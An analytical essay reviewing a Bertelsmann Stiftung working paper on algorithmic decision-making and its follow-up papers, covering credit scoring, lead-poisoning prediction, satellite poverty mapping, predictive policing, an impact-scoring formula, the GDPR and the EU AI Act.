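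More data can help people too. Many Americans have a "thin file", with too few loans on record for a reliable credit score. When the Policy and Economic Research Council tested including electricity and telephone bills, 25 percent of people with thin files moved into a better risk category and 6 percent into a worse one. Paying these bills is at least closely related to repaying a loan. Lischka and Klingel found no independent evaluation of models that use spelling or scrolling speed.

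Improper use and misuse need different remedies. An institution that has gradually stopped using a tool for its intended purpose can retrain its staff, restrict access and pay for the work it had planned. Those steps do little to stop a company that buys a score because the new use is profitable. Preventing misuse requires rules on who may obtain the score and for what purpose, and a way for the people concerned to find out how it was produced.

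Germany had some rules like this in 2017. Its data protection act required a scientifically recognised statistical method and banned predictions based on addresses alone. But the 2014 Schufa ruling treated the weighting of a person's data and the choice of comparison groups as trade secrets.

In December 2023, in another case about Schufa, the European Court of Justice was asked who makes the decision when a credit bureau calculates a score and a bank then refuses the loan. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such decisions are allowed only under certain conditions. Without this ruling, each company could have claimed that the other made the decision, the bureau because it grants no loans and the bank because it calculates no scores.

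In February 2025 the court ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to the result. Giving her a mathematical formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the outcome might be. A company that claims a trade secret can still keep its formula from the public, but it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Schufa has announced a simpler score that people can work out for themselves from twelve criteria.

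### Lead poisoning and the limits of better targeting

Lischka and Klingel's chapter on lead poisoning describes a use that hardly anyone would object to. Chicago inspected a home only after a child's blood test had shown too much lead. Eric Potash, who helped develop the city's prediction model, told the Harris School of Public Policy that the damage is permanent by then. The model was trained on 2.5 million blood tests and 120,000 home inspections. It ranks children and buildings by risk so that inspectors can come earlier.

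For this to help, the model has to pick the right home, an inspector has to visit and find the lead, and the owner has to remove it, all before the child swallows any. This sequence is the logic model, and the software improves only its first step. In 2015 Chicago had eleven inspectors and three nurses for this work, a quarter of the staff it had in 2010.

In *Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Childhood Lead Poisoning*, Potash, Ghani and colleagues (2020) tested the model on 6,812 Chicago children in a nutrition programme for low-income families. It clearly outperformed a simpler statistical model. Carnegie Mellon University, where Ghani works, says the model was right for 15.5 percent of the children it rated at highest risk, roughly twice the rate of earlier models. If each inspector makes as many visits as before and finds twice as many children at risk, a quarter of the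 staff will still find only about half as many as the full staff did with the older method.

There is still good reason to target. Hawthorne (2015), in *Lead Paint Poisons Poor Chicago Kids as City Spends Less on Cleanup*, reported that some areas had had no cases in years, while children in the poorest parts of the city were harmed at up to six times the average rate. But most of the decline in lead poisoning came without prediction. According to the Chicago Department of Public Health's *Lead Poisoning Prevention*, one in four children tested in the late 1990s had elevated lead levels, compared with fewer than one in 100 today. In the worst-affected neighbourhoods, the share was 3.5 percent by 2019, according to webinar notes from the National Center for Healthy Housing (2019).

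Ghani told GovInsider in 2017 that trials had begun the previous August and that the system would go citywide within weeks. The 2020 study tested how well the model ranked children but did not establish whether earlier visits protected them. Other researchers have taken up the method. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* treats the Chicago model as the precedent for predicting risk at individual addresses.

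The choice of remedy also remains open. In 2024 Benjamin Huynh, Elizabeth Chin and Mathew Kiang estimated that about two-thirds of Chicago's children under six were exposed to lead in their drinking water. Inspecting homes for old paint does not address lead pipes under the street. Programs can also still lose staff at short notice. WPR (2025) reported that federal experts helping Milwaukee deal with lead in its schools lost their jobs in April 2025. The government later rehired experts, according to Glavinskas, but grants for removing lead from homes were still at risk.

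### Measuring poverty from space

Poverty, unlike lead in blood, has no agreed unit, and Lischka and Klingel use satellite maps to show what a programmer needs before a computer can predict it. Aid organisations want to know which villages are poorest, but household surveys are expensive. By the chapter's count, 39 of 59 African countries held fewer than two surveys between 2000 and 2010, though the total of 59 is doubtful because Africa has only about 54 internationally recognised states. Night-time satellite images are free and can indicate wealth, since richer places are usually brighter, but they can't distinguish between the poorest villages, which are all equally dark.

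Neal Jean and colleagues at Stanford University got around this in 2016 by training in two steps. A few hundred surveyed villages are too few examples to train a neural network. So the researchers first trained one to predict from a daytime photograph how bright the same place is at night, for which they had almost unlimited examples. The network learned to pick out features such as roads, farmland and roofing material. The researchers then trained a much simpler statistical model to relate these features to the survey results. This model could estimate spending and wealth in villages that no one had surveyed.

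In Rwanda, the images explained 75 percent of the variation in household wealth between places, compared with 62 percent for an older method based on mobile phone records. The working paper calls these r² values, 0.75 and 0.62, "correlation coefficients", but the correlations are about 0.87 and 0.79. Rwanda had the best result of the five countries, across which the images explained 55 to 75 percent of the variation in wealth. In the four countries with suitable data, they explained only 37 to 55 percent of the variation in spending. The preface's claim that the method works "almost as well" as surveys is therefore too generous, especially for spending, the usual basis for defining extreme poverty.

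Lischka and Klingel see it as an advantage that experts had debated these measures long before anyone used them to train software. The programmers did not have to invent a definition of poverty. Still, wealth and spending are different, and aid may go to different villages depending on which one is mapped. Both maps also show village averages, which hide a poor family in a better-off village.

Governments have since used such maps to hand out money. In 2020 Togo needed to make emergency payments during the pandemic but had no up-to-date register of poor households. With the charity GiveDirectly and a team of researchers, it used satellite-based estimates to choose the 100 poorest cantons, or local districts, and then used phone records to find the poorest people within them. Emily Aiken and colleagues reported in 2022 that this approach wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than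 the geographic alternatives the government had considered. It would have wrongly excluded 9 to 35 percent more than a hypothetical complete social register.

Lischka and Klingel feared that aid might bypass poor people in areas that look well-off by national standards. Choosing whole cantons carries that risk, and using phone records also risks missing people without phones. But in an emergency the realistic alternative was a cruder method. Satellite-based wealth estimates are now available for 135 low- and middle-income countries, so a lack of maps is no longer the main limit.

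### Burglary forecasts and the police response

When a burglary forecast sends police to a place, their presence may affect both how many burglaries happen there and how many offences they record. A satellite image of a village, by contrast, does not change when an aid organisation looks at it.

The forecasts rest on the "near-repeat" theory, which holds that after one burglary the risk of another nearby rises for a while, perhaps because offenders return to streets they know. The German program Precobs looks for signs of serial burglars in the time, loot, type of building and method of break-in, and marks squares of 250 by 250 metres. The American program PredPol adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. In simplified form, the expected rate of crime in a square is:

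rate now = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × time since that crime)

Here μ is the square's usual rate, θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly the extra risk fades. PredPol showed the police the 20 squares with the highest rates. Each square measured 150 by 150 metres.

PredPol's developers tested it in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, and reported in 2015 that it predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a human analyst. They also found less crime when officers spent more time in the marked squares. The physicist and writer Sidney Perkowitz objected that the comparison involved only four analysts, who may not have been very good. Low crime could also explain the longer patrols, since officers have more time to visit the squares on quiet days. A trial of different software in Shreveport, Louisiana, found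 no reduction in property crime. Saunders and colleagues note that the idea may have been wrong, the trial may have been too small, or some districts may not have carried out the plan.

Lischka and Klingel ask whether patrols merely push crime into the next street, and say that research had not settled this. But in 2012 Anthony Braga, Andrew Papachristos and David Hureau had reviewed trials of ordinary hot-spot policing and found that nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. Their review does not prove the same for professional burglars, who may travel further, but it makes displacement a weaker objection than the chapter suggests.

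Biased records are a bigger problem for some crimes than for others. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that fewer than half of violent crimes in the US are reported to the police, and an even smaller share of household property crimes. It also describes a study in which the Human Rights Data Analysis Group applied a forecasting algorithm to drug crimes recorded in Oakland, California, in 2010. The algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer neighbourhoods.

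Drug crimes are especially prone to a feedback loop because they are mostly discovered by the police. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but the records show six offences in one and five in the other. The software sends the only patrol to the first, and the patrol records five more offences there each week. After ten weeks the records show 56 offences against five, although both neighbourhoods still have the same amount of drug dealing. The loop is weaker for burglary, because victims call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. It doesn't disappear, since some people report burglaries less often than others.

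PredPol's developers also looked for bias in arrests in a randomised trial in Los Angeles, published in 2018. They found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of people arrested between days when patrols followed the software and days when they followed a human analyst. But if analysts already sent patrols to certain neighbourhoods too often, software that did the same would pass this test.

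Independent evidence gave little support to either product. Dominik Gerstner of the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg evaluated the Precobs pilot in the German state of Baden-Württemberg and found at most moderate effects, which were hard to separate from those of other causes. The state gave up the program in 2019. Burglaries fell across Germany from about 167,000 in 2015 to about 54,000 in 2021, which left fewer to predict and made it harder to credit the software with any improvement.

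Kent's police dropped PredPol in 2018, and the Los Angeles police dropped it in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, when the police technology company SoundThinking took over parts of it. Also in 2023, the news site The Markup checked 23,631 of Geolitica's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Plainfield police said they had hardly used the forecasts, so the misses can't be explained, as they normally could be, by patrols scaring burglars away.

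## The opportunities and risks it listed, and the project agenda that followed

Despite failures like those in Plainfield and Chicago, Lischka and Klingel do not recommend that institutions abandon such software. Their conclusion contains a table of opportunities and risks, which is separate from the nine needs for action although it also has nine entries. The needs for action are things to do, whereas these entries are features of software-based decisions, each with a good and a bad side:

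| Dimension | Opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normative assumptions | Designers must settle questions such as what is fair in advance, so society can debate them first | The design hides these choices, and people later accept them as fixed |
| Data | Software finds patterns in more data than people can analyse | Distorted data seem objective once software has processed them |
| Consistency | Every case gets the same treatment | Every case gets the same mistake |
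| Scalability | One decision logic can serve almost any number of cases cheaply | A few systems dominate, and software decides more often than society wants |
| Verifiability | Designers can make software explainable and open to checks | Operators often allow few independent checks |
| Adaptability | New data can correct a system | The system may correct itself in only one direction |
| Efficiency | Analysing data costs less | The savings hide a shortage of money or staff |
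| Personalization | Services once reserved for a few become affordable | Only a privileged few still get a human evaluator |
| Human perception | Predictions can be more reliable than those of experts, who gain time for other work | People trust the software too much |

In most rows, the opportunity and the risk come from the same property. Consistency is the clearest case. If one of 50 clerks with equal caseloads misreads a certain foreign school certificate, about one in 50 applicants with that certificate suffers, but if a program contains the same mistake, all of them do. One change to the program fixes the mistake for everyone, but someone has to notice it first. An office can't simply remove the risk and keep the benefit, because letting staff overrule the program in unusual cases brings back some of the arbitrariness the office wanted to remove.

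The row on adaptability restates the problem of falsifiability. If hiring software gets no data on the suitable people it rejected, its corrections may only lead it to reject more applicants.

Verifiability is different because an operator can make software explainable without keeping outsiders from inspecting it. The risk comes from the operator's choices, so a law or contract can reduce it without giving up the benefit. The two effects listed under personalization are also separate, since a company could offer cheap recommendations to everyone without taking human evaluators away from most people.

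The table has no weights, so readers can't use it to judge whether a particular system does more good than harm. Krüger and Lischka later condensed its opportunities into three: consistency, efficiency and the ability to handle complex tasks. For consistency, they cited a 2014 German study, which is better evidence than the disputed study of Israeli parole hearings. In the German study, applicants with a German name had to send five applications on average to get an interview, while those with a Turkish name had to send seven.

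Their example of a complex task is the system that assigns pupils to secondary schools in New York. In its first year, the number of pupils left without a place fell from 31,000 to 3,000. But the city's Independent Budget Office found that pupils with below-average grades tended to end up in below-average schools. The system had worked as intended, because the pupils or their parents had asked for these schools. Whether it should satisfy preferences or weaken the link between home background and education is a political question that better software can't resolve.

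### Three requests

Lischka and Klingel end by asking researchers to study sources of error systematically, from the definition of a system's goal to its use in society. They also want quality criteria for all these steps, with the nine needs for action as a starting point. Finally, they want scrutiny to stop depending on a few organisations with the time and money to investigate, such as ProPublica and the French student group.

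*Wo Maschinen irren können* (2018), the fourth paper of the series, took up the first request. In it, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig, whose earlier work is cited in *When Machines Judge People*, follows a system along a chain of people. Researchers devise a general method, programmers implement it, data scientists choose the data and fit the method to the task, and a company or public authority interprets the result and acts on it. Each of them can make a mistake that the others do not see. For example, a programmer may implement a method correctly without knowing that a police force will later apply it to data full of gaps. The chain makes the request more precise because it links each type of error to someone who could have prevented it.

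The other two requests led to several papers. Kilian Vieth and Ben Wagner proposed a way to decide which systems need the strictest standards. Two legal scholars examined whether EU data protection law could provide the missing scrutiny, and Julia Krüger and Lischka collected remedies.

### A formula for the potential impact on participation

Vieth and Wagner turn the idea that different systems deserve different standards into a calculation:

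potential impact = D × P × (sum of seven criteria)

D is 1 if a computer runs the decision system and 0 if not. P is 1 if the system evaluates people and 0 if not. Each of the seven criteria adds 0 to 2 points, in half-point steps. The result is their sum multiplied by the two filters, D and P, so it lies between 0 and 14. Spell-checking gets 1 for D but 0 for P, so its result is 0.

Vieth and Wagner examine three other examples. In predictive policing, the police use crime forecasts. People get platform work through online services whose software assigns and rates jobs. In telematics insurance, an app reports how young drivers drive, and careful drivers pay less.

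| Criterion | What raises the score | Predictive policing | Platform work | Telematics insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | The operator has few rivals or holds state power | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dependency | People can't easily switch or do without the system | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Self-determination | People have little real influence on the decision | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptation | People change their behaviour to suit the system | 1 | 2 | 1 |
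| Reach | The system affects many people | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| System change | The system alters basic principles, such as shared risk | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination | The system may disadvantage certain groups | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | **10.5** | **7.5** | **2.5** |

A high score means that a system could do a lot of good or a lot of harm, and so deserves a closer look. In the preface, Lischka and Müller-Eiselt suggest that many people would find an insurer monitoring their driving more menacing than the police predicting burglaries on certain streets. The formula gives the police system the higher score, mainly because people can switch insurers but not police forces.

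The burglary example also shows a weakness in the second filter, P. Vieth and Wagner define it as covering systems that evaluate people "or the characteristics and products clearly associated with them". But Precobs, the German burglary program, rates squares on a map, and Lischka and Klingel write that its data "are not personal" and include nothing about offenders or victims. On a strict reading, P is therefore 0, and the total falls from 10.5 to 0.

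Vieth and Wagner don't discuss this. They state that predictive policing evaluates human characteristics. That is true of the Chicago predictions about individuals, which they mention in an earlier chapter, but their preface is clearly about forecasts for streets. They could defend the score by arguing that people in a marked square meet more police because of where they live. Their chapter on the filter describes a similar case, in which software rejects a disproportionate number of job applicants from certain neighbourhoods, but that software does evaluate the applicants. A filter based on whether the output changes how an institution treats people would work better, because it would include burglary forecasts and still exclude spell-checking.

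The seven criteria also have problems. A criterion that the scorer can't evaluate gets 0 points, so platform work gets none for reach, although it exists in many industries. With 2 points for reach, it would score 9.5, close to the score for predictive policing. A system may therefore score lower because its operator discloses little about it, even though secrecy is a reason to examine it more closely.

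The criterion of self-determination also changes meaning between examples. For predictive policing it measures how freely police officers can decide, and for car insurance how freely the customer can. A resident whose street the software has marked has no influence on the forecast, and so would probably give predictive policing more than half a point on this criterion.

Vieth and Wagner call the method a quick first check and warn against fixed thresholds, though they think it reasonable to drop telematics insurance from further study because it scored only 2.5. They suggest that people with different backgrounds score the same system and compare their answers. This is probably the best use of the formula, since the disagreement over Precobs is more informative than either score, 0 or 10.5.

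### What data protection law could and could not do

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, a year after the working paper appeared. In *Was bringt die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung für automatisierte Entscheidungssysteme?*, Dreyer and Schulz (2018) examined whether the GDPR would make ADM easier to check and correct. The regulation restricts an automated decision only if software makes it without human involvement, it uses personal data, and it has legal or similarly serious effects. Even then, the regulation allows broad exceptions, including when the person concerned consents.

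Several of the working paper's cases would fail at least one of the three conditions. A judge who reads a risk score still makes the final decision, and Precobs uses no personal data. Software that rejects job applicants before anyone has seen their documents would meet all three.

People who are subject to such a decision can ask about the "logic involved" and demand that a human review the decision. Dreyer and Schulz think these rights help individuals but do little for groups. A rejected applicant may learn something about her own case, but somebody has to compare many cases to discover that the software rejects women more often than equally qualified men. The GDPR gives neither the applicant nor an independent researcher a right to inspect the system itself.

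Dreyer and Schulz therefore suggest checks that go beyond the GDPR. Experts could examine a system confidentially to protect the company's secrets, and consumer and competition law could help people get wrong decisions corrected faster. Legislators could borrow tools from antitrust law to keep several systems in use. Data protection authorities could also require impact assessments for systems not covered by the rules on automated decisions.

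Bertelsmann Stiftung's short English account, *Monitoring algorithmic systems will need more than the EU’s GDPR*, makes the gap in the GDPR look bigger than it is. It says that if a human makes the final decision with the help of an algorithm, for example on a loan, "the GDPR does not apply". Only the special rules on automated decisions do not apply, as Dreyer and Schulz write. The rest of the regulation still covers the applicant's personal data. Since the Schufa ruling of 2023, even the special rules can apply to a credit score if the lender draws strongly on it.

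### Remedies in four fields

Krüger and Lischka collected proposals from researchers, companies, politicians and campaigners and sorted them into four fields. A shorter version, *Was zu tun ist, damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen*, phrases the first three as questions: whether a system has a sensible goal, whether it achieves that goal, and whether there are enough different systems and operators. The fourth field covers the surrounding conditions, such as the law and the skills of the authorities.

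For the first field, they propose that operators document whose interests a system serves, tell people when software is judging them, and involve those people in the design. For the second, they want better data, a legal basis for inspections, ways to object, public oversight and support for civil society. These measures are the fullest answer to the working paper's third request, because they would give watchdogs money and rights of access as well as adding a public authority. For diversity, they suggest opening up training data and using state purchasing to support different systems.

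The first two fields are hard to separate in practice. Krüger and Lischka illustrate this with the face recognition trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station, where software compared passers-by with photographs of wanted people. About 160,000 people pass through the station each day, so if the software wrongly flags 1 percent of them, the police get 1,600 false alarms. They can reduce this number by requiring a closer match, but then they miss more wanted people. Engineers can measure both kinds of error, but they can't work out from the measurements how many innocent people the police should stop to find one suspect.

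In *Machines in the Service of humankind?*, the English edition of their paper, Lischka and Krüger (2018) present these proposals as an answer to the fatalistic belief that technology determines its own social effects. The list of more than a dozen measures does not show which work best, which limits its use to a ministry that could afford only two or three. In 2018, hardly anyone had tested the measures on ADM.

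### From papers to rules, and the project's successor

In March 2019 the foundation and the Berlin think tank iRights.Lab published the Algo.Rules, which come closest to the quality criteria that Lischka and Klingel had requested. Under its nine rules, developers and operators should, among other things, define who is responsible, document a system's goals and expected effects, label it, keep it under control, monitor its impact and set up a way to complain. The rules do not match the nine needs for action one to one. Diversity, for example, has no rule of its own, presumably because a single operator can't ensure that its competitors use different software.

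The project also looked for cases in Europe. Lischka and Müller-Eiselt had quoted the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch in the working paper's preface, and in January 2019 the foundation and AlgorithmWatch published *Automating Society*, a survey of automated decisions in the EU. The foundation's press release for the survey, *Die Maschinen entscheiden bereits mit* (2019), describes software in Finland that analysed job seekers' private emails to build personality profiles, a case similar to Kyle Behm's in the United States. A second edition of the survey in 2020 covered 16 countries.

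In September 2022 the foundation replaced the Ethics of Algorithms project with reframe[Tech], subtitled "Algorithms for the Common Good". The new project works to improve oversight of algorithmic systems and promote their use for public benefit, for instance by charities and public authorities. Its website also hosts the older project's papers. The new name reflects a shift in emphasis, since the working paper was mostly about preventing harm.

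The working paper's influence is clearest in the series itself. Vieth and Wagner take much of their material on courts, policing and job applications from it, and Krüger and Lischka cite it for their list of opportunities. Other publications in the series also repeat its mistakes. Vieth and Wagner write that 60 to 70 percent of applicants in the UK and the United States face automated tests, and the preface to Dreyer and Schulz gives "up to 70 percent" for both countries, although the original estimate covered only the United States. The figures in the working paper and both of these publications go back to the same newspaper article, so they don't confirm one another.

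The series also reached readers outside the foundation. The short version of Krüger and Lischka's paper appeared in a 2018 volume on algorithms in government from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2022), an article about who is responsible when an organisation relies on algorithmic decision-making systems, cites Vieth and Wagner and Zweig's paper on the speed and efficiency of such systems. These citations suggest that researchers found the papers useful, but they are not evidence that the papers changed any law or system.

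### The nine uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, follows the same basic idea as the working paper: the rules depend on what people use a system for. The Act bans some uses, calls others "high-risk" and attaches duties to them, and leaves most of the rest alone or asks only for transparency. It would treat the nine uses roughly as follows if they took place in the EU:

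| Use | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Predictions of reoffending | High-risk; banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Lists of people at risk of involvement in shootings | High-risk, whether the police predict victims or offenders; the same ban applies to predictions of offending |
| Predictions of lead poisoning | Not clearly listed; high-risk if the system decides who is eligible for an essential public service |
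| Poverty maps | Not listed if they rate only places |
| Face recognition by police | High-risk for searches of stored images; live identification in public places banned with exceptions |
| Personality tests for job applicants | High-risk |
| University admissions | High-risk |
| Burglary forecasts by location | Not listed if they rate only places |
| Credit scoring | High-risk when used to judge a person's creditworthiness |

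Under the EU AI Act, COMPAS would probably be high-risk rather than banned, because it uses a defendant's criminal record as well as questions about attitudes. The Act lists predictions about people, so it leaves out burglary forecasts, which are about places. Vieth and Wagner's formula has the same gap. A burglary forecasting system that could score 10.5 out of 14 for its potential impact may therefore have no high-risk duties.

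The Act also applies only to AI, which it defines as systems that infer how to produce their output. Its recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people. Krüger and Lischka class Precobs and the French admissions system APB as programs of this kind. APB caused harm through a simple rule about school districts, and an identical system today might fall outside the Act. The working paper's broader term, ADM, covers such systems.

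The Act's list also leaves out the working paper's main example of misuse, the use of credit scores to price car insurance. It includes risk assessment and pricing only for life and health insurance. A separate ban on "social scoring" prohibits certain kinds of unfavourable treatment in contexts unrelated to those the data came from. That is close to what Lischka and Klingel mean by misuse, but the recitals exempt lawful evaluations for a specific purpose, so it is uncertain how far the ban would apply to insurance.

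The bans have applied since February 2025. The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027. On that timetable, an employer who screens applicants with AI in late 2026 must comply with the bans and the GDPR, but not yet with the high-risk duties.

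Several of those duties correspond to needs for action. Operators will have to follow the provider's instructions for use, which addresses improper use. Providers will have to monitor their systems after sale and limit feedback loops in any that keep learning. They must also design their systems so that human overseers are aware of the temptation to trust a system too much, which is the risk in the last row of the working paper's table. The Act does not require anyone to keep a variety of systems in use.

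When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must consider, among other things, how many people the use affects, whether they can opt out, and how much power the operator has over them. Vieth and Wagner had scored much the same factors in 2017, calling them reach, dependency and competition. But the Act does not cite Vieth and Wagner, and others had proposed similar scales before the Commission published its draft in 2021. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, for example, recommended five levels of risk in 2019.

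The request for broader scrutiny is only partly met. Regulators will be able to demand documentation and, in some cases, source code, so investigations will no longer depend on journalists and volunteers alone. Public authorities will have to register most high-risk systems in an EU database. But entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section the public can't see. A newsroom that wants to examine a police risk score will therefore still have to get the data by other means, as ProPublica did in Florida.
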